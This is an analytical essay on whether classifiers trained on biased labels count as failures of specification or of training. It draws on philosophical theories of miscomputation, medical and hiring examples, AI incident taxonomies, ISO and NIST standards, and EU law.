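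A training procedure doesn't quite reproduce the labels it is given. Suppose a model can distinguish photographs of 100 soft-featured men from photographs of everyone else, but not from one another. It has to give all 100 the same output, and training selects the output that disagrees with fewer of their labels.

| Men the workers marked as female | Classifier's answer for all 100 | Disagreements with the labels | Men wrongly classified |
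|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Male | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | Female | 40 | 100 |

The classifier fits the labels equally well in both cases. When 40 labels are wrong, the procedure corrects the workers' errors by following the majority, and the classifier is right about every man. When 60 are wrong, following the majority makes the classifier wrong about every man, including the 40 who were labeled correctly. The labels caused all 100 errors, in the sense that correct labels would have prevented them, but the procedure's way of handling disagreement raised the number of errors from 60 to 100.

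A company in a dispute can usually defend its model by choosing "reproduce these labels" as the standard, because training makes most models fairly good at that. UnitedHealth did something like this when it defended its algorithm as highly predictive of cost. A company's statements to its developers and customers before the dispute are better evidence of what it meant the system to do.

### A translation system that followed its data

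Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, discusses the same question through an imaginary classroom debate about a real case. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the land of the villain in *The Lord of the Rings*. It translated the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". The system had learned terms that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

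One pupil, Tau, objects that this was not an error, because Google Translate followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Omega replies that the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately. Tau calls that a marketing slogan. The teacher suggests looking at how Google fixed the problem. Beta concludes that the program had merely received bad input if Google removed the offending text, but contained a mistake if Google had to change the algorithm. Epsilon finds it strange that whether the program was mistaken should depend on how Google fixed the problem.

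Epsilon's doubt is justified. Engineers can often fix a fault in several places and may choose the easiest, so the place of the repair is poor evidence of the cause. But a decision to repair the output at all is better evidence of the standard. If Google had wanted only to reproduce the usage in its training texts, it would have had no reason to object to "Mordor". By Turner's test, accurate translation had authority over the system, even if nobody had written it down in any detail. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company may change an output it considers correct out of embarrassment, or leave a real error alone because nobody complained.

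Beta also suggests that training data needs a specification of its own. For the face classifier, that might define "male" and "female", explain how to handle doubtful photographs and require the company to ask a sample of the people shown. The workers' labels could then be wrong by a written standard, which would make it easier to tell a failure of specification from a failure of training. The fault would be in the document if the workers had followed it, and in the labelling if they had ignored it.

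Such a document would probably still have gaps. Epsilon points out that developers never quite know when a specification is complete, and that nobody would have thought to rule out "Mordor" before it appeared. Mathematicians similarly revised the definition of a polyhedron as people came up with awkward shapes. The company may not have considered whether to classify people by appearance or by identity until the soft-featured man complained. If so, part of the verdict on his case is a decision about what the system should have been for, which inspecting the system could not reveal.

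### Labels that are consistent, complete and wrong

Buda and colleagues apply Fresco and Primiero's distinction between mistakes and failures to the training sample. They classify inconsistent data as mistakes and incomplete data as failures. For example, two copies of one photograph with different labels would be inconsistent, and a sample without soft-featured men would be incomplete.

Biased labels can be wrong even when they are consistent and nothing is missing from the data. For example, workers might label every photograph in a sample that includes soft-featured men in the right proportion, but mark all of these men as female.

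Labels can be more consistent when bias affects all of them than when it affects only some. Suppose 100 equally qualified people have the same recorded features and should all be labeled positive. If bias flips half of the labels, the dataset contains 50 positives and 50 negatives for people who look identical, which an auditor would notice. If bias flips all of them, the labels all agree, just as they would if none had flipped.

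Buda and colleagues could reply that they never meant the list to be exhaustive. They write that data errors fall along "a number of different data quality dimensions", and accuracy could be one of these. This fills the gap, but accuracy is harder to check than the other two. A developer can search a file for contradictions and compare it with a list of the kinds of people it should cover. To check accuracy, the developer needs the true answers from another source, because the same records can come from populations with different flip rates, as in the example of 1,000 candidates.

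They could also say that biased labels are inconsistent with the designer's intention. Their example of an inconsistent training procedure is a mismatch between two of its settings, so the word can describe how one part relates to another. But a sample without soft-featured men also conflicts with the designer's intention. Incompleteness would then be a kind of inconsistency, and distinguishing between the two would be useless.

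The best reply comes later in the same paper, where Buda and colleagues consider users as well as designers. They define an "implementation miscomputation" as a case in which some part of the system, possibly the training sample, implements the designer's intentions badly. They judge accuracy against the facts about the world and fairness against an ideal, unbiased distribution. By this definition, the mislabelled photographs are an error in the sample, no matter how consistent and complete they are. They also describe how errors can grow from one part of the system to the next, as happened when 60 wrong labels led to 100 wrong answers.

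They suggest measuring such errors by the distance between the system's distribution and the reference distribution, but the result depends on which distributions one compares. Suppose a sample shows 500 men and 500 women, and workers mark 50 soft-featured men as female and 50 hard-featured women as male. One label in ten is wrong, but the totals are unchanged, so the distance between them is zero. To detect these errors, an auditor would have to compare the labels with the truth separately for soft-featured and hard-featured people.

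The definition also assumes that the designer's intentions match the facts or the unbiased ideal. If the designers of the hospital algorithm wanted only to predict spending, their accurate cost labels implemented that intention well. The sicker Black patients who missed out on extra care could then object only to the intention itself.

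## Accounts that judge correctness by users and purposes

In *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, Buda and Primiero (2024) deny that designers alone set the standard for a system. Their "users" include programmers, owners, policymakers and the people who receive the outputs, as well as other programs such as operating systems. A system is "pragmatically correct" if and only if all these users' ways of using it and demands on it converge. In a later paper, Buda and colleagues, including Manganini, mention data labellers as another kind of user but leave them out of the analysis for simplicity.

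### How a use becomes correct

Manganini's *Bias and Miscomputation* illustrates the theory with traffic lights at a crossroads. The specification requires at least one of the two lights to be red at all times. A small fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so both are red, and pedestrians begin to cross during the pause. The designer, who planned only for vehicles, considers the pause a fault, while the pedestrians think the lights have started working properly. If the habit spreads, the designer may write the pause into the specification instead of repairing the fault.

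Designers can also forbid a new use. Buda and colleagues compare two unplanned uses of Microsoft software that both began in 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi started painting pictures with Excel's drawing tools, and Excel's developers later improved those tools. Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by email and stole passwords. The developers responded by blocking downloaded macros (small programs inside documents) by default. In the older taxonomy of errors, both uses were misfunctions. Under the new theory, a "pragmatic miscomputation" occurs only when a system allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids, which can include the virus but not the paintings.

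### Errors of implementation and instruction

Buda and colleagues use the term "implementation miscomputation" for an error in which part of a system carries out the designer's intentions badly. For systems that learn from data, they define a second kind of error, the instruction miscomputation, in which the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or with the user's information.

Buda and colleagues illustrate both instruction and implementation miscomputations with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which they tested 64 times between August 2024 and May 2025. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic pictures of varied people, but requests for a person holding a knife produced male cartoon characters, including a tomato, and none had a knife. Buda and colleagues blame an automatic safeguard against violent or racially biased pictures. The missing knife is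 an instruction miscomputation, and the all-male cast is an implementation miscomputation. Adding "in the kitchen" to the request produced realistic people with knives, but still not an even mix of men and women.

People who use a classifier rarely type instructions, but the second definition can still apply to them. If a classifier labels a man "female", its output conflicts with information he has about himself. Doctors who wanted to find the sickest patients could make a similar complaint about the hospital algorithm, even if its designers had wanted only to predict costs. A theory that considered only designers' intentions could not account for the doctors' complaint.

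The definition should be more precise, though, because Buda and colleagues refer to users' "informational states", which could include false beliefs. If a doctor wrongly believes that a patient is healthy, a correct diagnosis would then count as a miscomputation.

### Three standards for one classifier

Buda and colleagues measure a system's distance from a reference distribution. The tester could use the training sample, the real population or an ideal population without bias as the reference, and the verdict depends on that choice.

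Suppose 40% of the applicants from some group would repay a loan, but two in five of their positive labels have been flipped to negative, so only 24% appear as good borrowers in the training sample. Suppose also that 50% would repay if the group had the same access to steady jobs as everyone else, and that someone proposes this rate as the ideal. The table shows how far each of three possible classifiers is from each reference, in percentage points.

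| Share of the group approved | From the training sample (24%) | From the real population (40%) | From the ideal (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| 40% | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 26 | 10 | 0 |

If the tester tolerates a difference of five points, each classifier is correct by one standard and wrong by the other two.

The purpose of the decision can often settle which standard to use. A lender has good reason to choose the real population, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too. A college that offers places to widen people's opportunities has a better case for the ideal. The training sample is the right standard only for someone who wants to imitate the labellers, but it is the only one of the three that a developer can read directly from the data file.

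### Does anything fix what a program computes?

Manganini has a more radical reason for looking beyond designers' intentions, adapted from an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. In the argument, a person has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing, including the person's mental images and dispositions, makes it true that they meant addition by "+", and therefore that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

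Applied to computers, the argument runs as follows:

1. On the leading accounts, a specification fixes a program's function by expressing what its designer wants.
2. A specification consists of symbols, such as "Red" in the rule for the traffic lights, and what these require depends on what the designer meant by them.
3. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there is no fact about what the designer meant.
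4. So there is no fact about which function the program implements.

Watching the machine doesn't settle whether a strange output is a breakdown or the proper result of a strange function, because the machine processes only a finite number of inputs and its parts wear out. Manganini concludes that there is no fact about which it is, a stronger claim than that nobody can be certain.

Manganini's solution resembles Kripke's. For Kripke, people can properly say that someone means addition when that person's answers agree with the community's. Manganini similarly holds that people can properly say a program implements a function when its users' demands converge. Buda and Primiero's theory therefore allows people to keep talking about what programs do in the ordinary way, without relying on facts about what a designer meant.

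The argument depends on Kripke's premise, which Manganini adopts without defending. The appeal to users' agreement also faces the original doubt, since users have so far agreed about a finite number of cases, and many different rules fit those. But even without scepticism about meaning, designers' intentions can be a poor standard for a classifier, since a company that never decided whether to classify by appearance or identity has no settled intention about some photographs.

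### Unfairness as a design error, and fairness as repair

Developers commonly attribute unfair predictions to poor design, especially poor training data. Manganini accepts that biased data matter but thinks, for three reasons, that calling them a design error is too narrow.

**Developers who only eliminate errors can miss what they could learn from them.** Changing a few pixels can make a good image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Many researchers treat such cases as glitches. Others point out that models trained on different data often misclassify the same altered images, which suggests that the models are detecting real patterns that people can't see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner compares these cases to the Doppler effect, which makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch. The effect misleads people until they understand it, and then they can use it to measure speed.

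A design fixed at one moment has to stay fair over time. Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and advises the applicant to pay off some debt, which may take years. If the bank has retrained the model by then, paying off the debt may no longer get the applicant the loan.

Developers who know their labels are biased often still test with them. This can make fairness seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't.

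The point about time has the most support from systems in use. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model treated nationalities about equally in testing but not in the pilot. The point about hidden information comes from altered images, but it also applies to biased labels. The hospital algorithm's errors led researchers to measure how much less hospitals spent on equally sick Black patients. The argument about testing is weaker in one respect, because Manganini claims that if the data contain no bias, the most accurate model is also the fairest. This claim does not account for accurate records of unfair treatment, such as the poor results of employees whose managers never trained them properly.

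Manganini's alternative draws on Steven Jackson's "broken-world thinking", which treats wear and breakdown as the normal condition of technology. On this view, fairness is the ongoing work of keeping a system fair, much of which goes unnoticed. The people who do this work include labellers in low-income countries, who often don't know what the system is for, and radiologists who check a model's outputs without getting credit. Ordinary users do some of it without realizing, by flagging false posts or reporting traffic jams.

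An invented but realistic story from a British report on medical devices shows what a repair might involve. Steven, who is white, and Yvonne, who is Black, reach hospital with similar symptoms of COVID-19. A pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, tends to read too high on dark skin. It shows low oxygen for Steven and barely normal oxygen for Yvonne, so a risk score sends only Steven to intensive care. Staff move Yvonne there after further tests show that her oxygen is lower than the device indicated, but by then she needs a ventilator.

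Here the bias is in an input rather than a training label. Manganini's proposed repair leaves the model and its data unchanged. It treats each reading as an answer that may be false, allows for more false answers for groups the instrument measures badly, and uses new evidence to correct the first prediction. This could help a hospital that can't retrain a model it bought, but only if the staff already know which groups those are.

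The line between repair and redesign is also hard to draw. Correcting a wrong label before a classifier is released counts as design, but making the same correction a year later is presumably repair. In practice, a company that accepts Manganini's view can't treat fairness as finished at release.

### Accurate labels for the wrong question

A classifier can fail its users even when every label is accurate. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) describes cases where the labels record one quantity but decision-makers need a slightly different one. He calls this mismatch target specification bias.

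His main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time. But another program, trained on the same records, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said this was probably because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

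Suppose that 16% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but a hospital gives them intensive care and only 6% die. Among its other pneumonia patients, who receive ordinary care, 10% die. A model that fits the hospital's records perfectly ranks the patients with asthma as safer, and a hospital that relied on it might withhold the treatment that had lowered their risk. To decide whom to admit, doctors need to know what each patient's risk would be if everyone received the same care, which the records do not contain.

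The pneumonia case differs from using spending as a proxy label for illness. Spending and illness are different kinds of thing, and Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by choosing another label. Death was the right kind of outcome for the pneumonia model, and nobody had miscounted the deaths. The unequal treatment was good medicine, so hospitals could not ethically stop it just to get cleaner data.

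Tal thinks metrology, the science of measurement, has a better way of reporting accuracy. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the estimate when they calibrate other clocks against that clock. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, relative to what decision makers need and with a margin of uncertainty.

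That is the right quantity to report, but it is much harder to check than agreement with labels. Physicists have a good theory of what disturbs caesium atoms, but nobody has an equally good theory of how patients would fare under care they didn't get. More records from the same hospital would repeat the same pattern. Someone must also decide what to hold equal. Tal points out, for example, that it would make little sense to treat a child with asthma according to the diagnosis an adult would have received.

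### Comparing the model, the data and the world

In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) sort failures by comparing what the model has learned (M), what the training and test data contain (D) and what the real setting requires (S). Ordinary testing compares only M with D, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model and the data share. Including S also explains how a model can become wrong without changing. A toxic-comment detector may work well on public forums and then flag harmless sarcasm in a private messaging app, because the new setting has different requirements.

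Labelling errors can appear in several regions of this scheme. The table applies them to the face classifier.

| Where the item is found | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S only | The data leave out a relevant case | The sample has no photographs of soft-featured men |
| D and S, but not M | A labeller marks a relevant case as irrelevant | A worker rejects such a man's photograph as unusable |
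| M, D and S | The case has the wrong label | A worker marks him as female |
| M and D, but not S | The model learns a pattern that doesn't hold in reality | Soft features mean "female" |

Maghool and Ceravolo are inconsistent about this. Their general account of wrong labels lists the first three regions, but their entry on labelling bias lists only the last two, probably because the scheme mixes cases with patterns. The mislabelled man is a case, and he exists in the world, the data and what the model has learned. The rule that soft features mean "female" is a pattern, and it holds only in the data and the model. An auditor should distinguish these, because a missing photograph needs more data, while a mislabelled one needs a new label.

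Maghool and Ceravolo also separate two kinds of evidence. Internal validity concerns whether a model's behaviour comes from its intended design, and external validity concerns whether that behaviour holds in other settings. They assign labelling bias to external validity, which fits the finding that biased test labels can hide biased training labels. But they admit that nobody can describe S completely, so a tester must choose which of the setting's requirements to check.

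### From correctness to trustworthiness

Engineers can sometimes prove that an ordinary program meets its specification. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model can at best approach correctness, so such a proof may not be available. Facts about the world may also conflict with what the designers consider fair. They therefore ask when people can trust a system's results instead of whether the system is correct. On their view, users who trust a system should still treat each prediction as a judgement to verify, and check that it is consistent with what everyone involved knows.

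Consistency is useful evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds when people share a bias. The program at St George's agreed closely with the selection panel because it had copied the panel's bias. To decide how far to trust an output, a user needs to know where the agreement came from. The accounts in this section, together with the studies of labelling, suggest asking:

- What do the labels record, and what did the developers want them to record?
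- How does that differ from what the user needs to know?
- Who chose the labels, what question did they answer, and did they know what the answers were for?
- Which kinds of people have no labels, and why?
- Did the test labels come from an independent source?

A doctor who asked the second question about the pneumonia model would have had reason to worry, even though its accuracy score gave no cause for concern. The answers may also justify trusting a model for only one purpose. The pneumonia model could be useful for estimating how many deaths a hospital should expect next year under its current practices, but dangerous to use when deciding whom to admit.

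### When users disagree

Buda and Primiero's definition requires all users' demands to converge, but often they don't. Manganini describes the specification as collecting a maximally consistent set of uses, one to which nobody can add another demand without contradiction. There can be more than one such set. Suppose the company wants its classifier to classify people by appearance, the soft-featured man wants it to use the gender he states, and both want it to delete photographs after use. The first and third demands form one maximal set, and the second and third form another. The theory gives no reason to prefer either. In Manganini's own account of machine learning, the designer accepts or rejects new behaviour, so the decision returns to the person whose authority the theory was supposed to limit.

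Correctness in this sense also depends on who counts as a user. If the rejected applicants at St George's don't count, the demands on the program largely converged, so it was close to correct. But if everyone affected counts, a single objection can prevent convergence, and hardly any system is correct.

A defender can reply that many disagreements shrink once people state their purposes. A company controlling entry to its building, for example, needs to recognise its employees but doesn't need to sort them by gender. Where a conflict remains, Tal recommends an "inclusive consultation" about what the system should predict. This lets people be heard, but it doesn't tell them how to decide if they still disagree afterwards. Testers can at least report separate verdicts, such as "correct by appearance, wrong by stated gender", rather than hide the conflict in one accuracy score.

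### Harm that nobody forbade

If only forbidden uses can be pragmatic miscomputations, a harmful output might not count as an error because nobody thought to forbid it in advance. For example, the first copies of ILOVEYOU did their damage before anyone had ruled out that use of macros. The problem is worse for classifiers. Manganini points out that a learned model has no functional specification in which designers could directly allow or forbid its behaviour. Taken literally, the definition might never apply to a learned model.

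The two later definitions can avoid the requirement of an explicit ban. A training sample can realise the designer's intentions badly, and an output can conflict with a user's request, without anyone having forbidden either. This works if the definitions describe separate kinds of error, as Buda and colleagues present them in 2025. In the thesis, Manganini introduces them as more detailed versions of the original definition, which would bring the requirement back. The 2025 reading works better for classifiers.

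On these accounts, some harmful outputs would still not be errors. If designers, buyers and doctors had all wanted an accurate prediction of spending and had got one, the hospital algorithm would not have miscomputed. Its use could still have been unjust, and people can condemn an unjust use without showing that the system malfunctioned.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

If labellers, developers, buyers and end users all shape a system, each can blame the others. Buda and colleagues want to avoid putting too much responsibility on developers, but leave how to divide it to future work.

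People who all influence a classifier need not be equally responsible for its errors. Responsibility for each decision can depend on who knew about the problem or could easily have found out, and who had the power to change it. A worker who labels photographs without knowing what the company will build can be held responsible for careless labels, but not for the decision to judge gender by looks. The company is responsible for that decision, since it wrote the question and could have asked a sample of the people in the photographs their gender. A hospital that buys a prediction of costs and uses it to measure need is responsible for that choice, whatever the developer did.

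This reply works only if someone has recorded who made each decision, and even the labelling policies for widely used datasets such as COCO and KITTI are hard to find. Manganini's emphasis on repair helps where the records are missing. A company may be unable to discover which worker mislabelled a photograph years ago, but it knows it is still running the classifier, and once a man has complained, it can correct the output or stop using the classifier.

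## How incident records, standards and laws classify such errors

Database editors, standards bodies and lawmakers have to classify harmful systems even when no one has established which part failed. A hypothetical hiring tool can show how their schemes differ.

A developer trains a classifier to choose which job applicants an employer should interview, using managers' past verdicts as labels. The test data contain 200 qualified applicants from an ethnic minority and 200 from the majority. The managers had marked all the qualified majority applicants as suitable, but only 120 of the minority ones. The classifier picks 170 of the qualified majority applicants (85%) and 110 of the qualified minority applicants (55%), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.30. The developer has only the managers' verdicts to test against. Of the 120 minority applicants they marked as suitable, the classifier picks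 102, which is also 85%, so the developer finds no gap.

Two different failures could produce these labels, and the resulting classifier would reject the same people in either case. If the developer asked the managers to judge which applicants would do the job well, and the managers underrated minority applicants, the failure is one of training, because the target was sound but the labels were bad evidence about it. If the developer set out to predict whom the managers would invite, the labels are accurate and the failure is one of specification, because the target was badly chosen.

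### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. It hosts several taxonomies because its editors assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no taxonomy covers the whole database.

One of the taxonomies, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has a field for causes inside the AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these counts for about 100 incidents, some with more than one code.

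| Code | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator truly intended | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or its inputs | 35 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |
| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control the system in operation | 16 |

There is no code for labelling. "Specification" here covers any departure from people's real intentions, not just from a written statement of what a system should do, so bad labels, a badly chosen target and an ordinary programming error could all qualify. A coder would probably choose "Specification" for the hiring tool, and might add "Assurance" because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

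Two cases in the AI Incident Database show how broadly the code "Specification" can apply. *Incident 37* concerns an experimental Amazon tool that reportedly learned to mark down women's résumés. Its training data came largely from men, so the cause may have been a shortage of women, biased verdicts on them, or both. The incident has the code regardless of which it was. *Incident 43*, which concerns the admissions program at St George's, has the same code. That program matched the selection panel's decisions, as its designer intended, so the code fits only if the relevant intention is the school's presumed wish to choose students fairly.

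A second taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies causes in more detail. Coders mark a cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the failure and "potential" if it probably did. Of the common categories, the closest to label bias is "distributional bias", which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists as a known cause of 39 incidents and a potential cause of 25. Labelling is not among the five most frequent causes of either kind. Labelling errors may rarely cause incidents, but coders would usually have no evidence of them even if they did, because news reports seldom describe how a company got its labels.

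In the taxonomy's first trial, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) coded 41 incidents and assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. Just over half of all their codes, including those for the systems' goals, were marked "potential" rather than known. Goals are nearly always known, and if all of them were, only about 39% of the codes for methods and causes were known.

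When a report gives few technical details, GMF coders infer the likely causes partly by analogy. They identify what the system was for, look up how earlier coders classified systems with the same goal, and combine this with expert knowledge. This is sensible, but it could spread mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues found that a proposed answer can sway labellers, so if early coders blamed distributional bias for several hiring tools, later coders might do the same with little new evidence. GMF guards against this by having coders link each code to a passage in the report and explain their reasoning, so others can check it.

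Other taxonomies in the database classify harm rather than its technical cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents coded under one of these, a later CSET taxonomy. A scheme from MIT records the type of risk, whether a person or an AI system caused it, and whether the outcome was intentional. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 200 incidents under "discrimination and toxicity". One of them is St George's, where the main cause is recorded as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional", although the panel's own decisions had been discriminatory.

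A language model assigns the MIT codes. MIT's *Incident overview* describes the model's agreement with a consensus of experts as comparable to the agreement between two experts. This is reassuring only if experts agree well with each other, and they may not agree well on causes because the reports contain so little information. Reporting is also voluntary, so the counts can't show how common biased classifiers are.

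### What "correct" means in technical standards

ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 international standard on the quality of AI systems, defines functional correctness as the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision its users need. It states that systems using machine learning don't usually give correct results in every circumstance. This definition is looser than the philosophers' definition of functional correctness, which allows no exceptions.

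Under the looser definition, not every useful classifier is incorrect, but a biased one can pass. The hiring tool finds 280 of the 400 qualified applicants, or 70%. If the employer's contract requires at least 65%, the tool meets that requirement while missing nearly half of the qualified minority applicants. A separate requirement for each group would reveal the problem only if the tester had better labels than the managers' verdicts.

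Two other documents classify bias by its source. The 2021 ISO technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 discusses labels and the labelling process under data bias, which it separates from human cognitive bias and from bias due to engineering decisions. The 2022 guidance on AI bias from NIST, the US standards agency, uses three categories: systemic, human, and statistical and computational.

One biased label can belong in several of these categories. A manager's prejudice is a human bias, a company's habit of recruiting from the same few schools is systemic, and the skewed dataset that results is a statistical problem. The categories are more useful for finding possible causes than for assigning an error to just one category. NIST stresses in its guidance that looking only at the data and the code would miss much of the problem.

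### Labels under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, treats recruitment tools as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 10* sets out what the management of data for such systems has to cover. Several items bear directly on labels:

- preparing the data, which includes annotation and labelling
- stating assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent"
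- examining the data for biases likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination

*Recital 67* in the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that datasets, "including the labels", should be as free of errors as possible.

These duties mostly concern how developers work. If the developer of the hiring tool never asked what the managers' verdicts measured, that would probably be a breach even if the verdicts happened to be fair. A developer who documented the assumptions, looked hard for bias and missed it might comply and still sell a discriminatory tool. The developer's own test against the managers' verdicts found no gap, so compliance would depend heavily on whether a regulator considered that test an adequate examination.

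None of this binds the developer yet, as legislators postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, which include hiring tools, is 2 December 2027. A product already on the market by then can stay outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. It's unclear whether retraining on corrected labels would count as such a change. If it did, a developer might delay the correction to avoid the rest of the Act's requirements.

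The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The law extends this permission to employers who use high-risk tools and to developers of other AI systems, but doesn't require either group to look for bias.

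The permission lets a tester find out who belongs to which group, but not who was truly qualified, so the developer of the hiring tool would still find no gap.

### When discrimination is a "serious incident"

The AI Act can also apply to the hiring tool because of the tool's outcomes. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the Act's definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms, including a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days, with shorter ones for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

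EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in recruitment, so a hiring tool that causes it could trigger the duty. The definition covers either an "incident" or "malfunctioning", so a developer who showed that the tool had worked exactly as designed would rebut only the second. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a classifier that accurately learned biased labels has failed.

The definition leaves other questions open because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, the Act defines many of its terms vaguely or not at all. The European Commission tried to clarify them in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), when it expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026. Article 73 itself was not postponed, but it binds only the providers of high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so Article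 73 probably has no effect on hiring tools before December 2027 either.

Noticing the harm is a bigger difficulty. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the developer's test shows equal treatment. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They warn that some widely spread harms come to light only if those affected report them. They also ask how to count a harm that one model does to many people. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 90 qualified minority applicants, compared with 30 from the majority. That might be one incident or dozens, and a database that counts it once gives it the same weight as a single wrongful rejection.

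The answer changes under other definitions. The definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, includes breaches of labour rights, which fits the hiring tool well. California's law on advanced AI models limits "critical safety incidents" to dangers such as stolen model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, so discriminatory hiring does not qualify, however many people it affects.

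### Compensation for a defective product

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product that can be defective. This settles, for legal purposes, a question that philosophers still dispute. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some circumstances a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

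The hiring tool would still rarely lead to compensation under this directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. According to the directive's introduction, discrimination and purely financial loss shouldn't trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant who lost a year's pay would have to sue under equality law, which the directive leaves intact. An applicant who developed depression might have a claim, but would need to persuade a court that fair selection is part of the *safety* people can expect from recruitment software.

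The outcome could be quite different for a medical classifier with the same fault. Suppose a classifier trained on labels that often miss tumours in younger women fails to detect a patient's tumour, which delays her treatment. She has suffered a physical injury, and a court could plausibly find the software unsafe. The directive allows compensation for some consequences of biased labels, but it does not count the bias itself as damage.

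### Whether the two histories would change the result

The table shows how these schemes apply to the two possible histories of the hiring tool's labels. The entries are likely interpretations, since no court or standards body has ruled on the example.

| Scheme | Managers misjudged applicants | Developer set out to copy the managers |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 cause | Specification | Specification, judged by the employer's aims |
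| ISO/IEC 25059 | Less correct for minority applicants | Mostly correct, if matching the managers is the requirement |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Possible fault in labelling and in the search for bias | Possible fault in the stated assumptions and in the search for bias |
| AI Act, serious incident | Yes, if it led to unlawful discrimination | Yes, on the same condition |
| Product Liability Directive | No compensation for the rejection alone | No compensation for the rejection alone |

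The standard is the only scheme that could yield opposite verdicts, because it leaves the employer and developer to decide what counts as a correct result. The duties in Article 10 cover different stages of the work, but a developer must meet all of them, so a regulator could find a breach without first deciding whether the failure was one of specification or of training. The other schemes can also be applied without making that distinction.

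There is a good reason for laws about outcomes not to depend on whether the error came from the managers' judgments or from the developer's choice of what to predict. A rejected applicant can't know what a developer and an employer said to each other years earlier, and would have little chance of winning a case that depended on proving it. The distinction matters more in disputes between the two companies. If the managers misjudged people, the developer may have a claim against the employer that supplied their verdicts. If the developer chose to predict the managers' decisions without telling the employer, the employer may have a claim against the developer.

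The repair also depends on which history occurred, because the developer needs better ratings in the first case and a different target in the second. The developer can't tell from a finding of discrimination which change to make. Article 10 may be more helpful, because it requires developers to state in advance what the labels are supposed to measure. An investigator could compare that statement with the instructions the managers received and the uses the developer advertised to employers.
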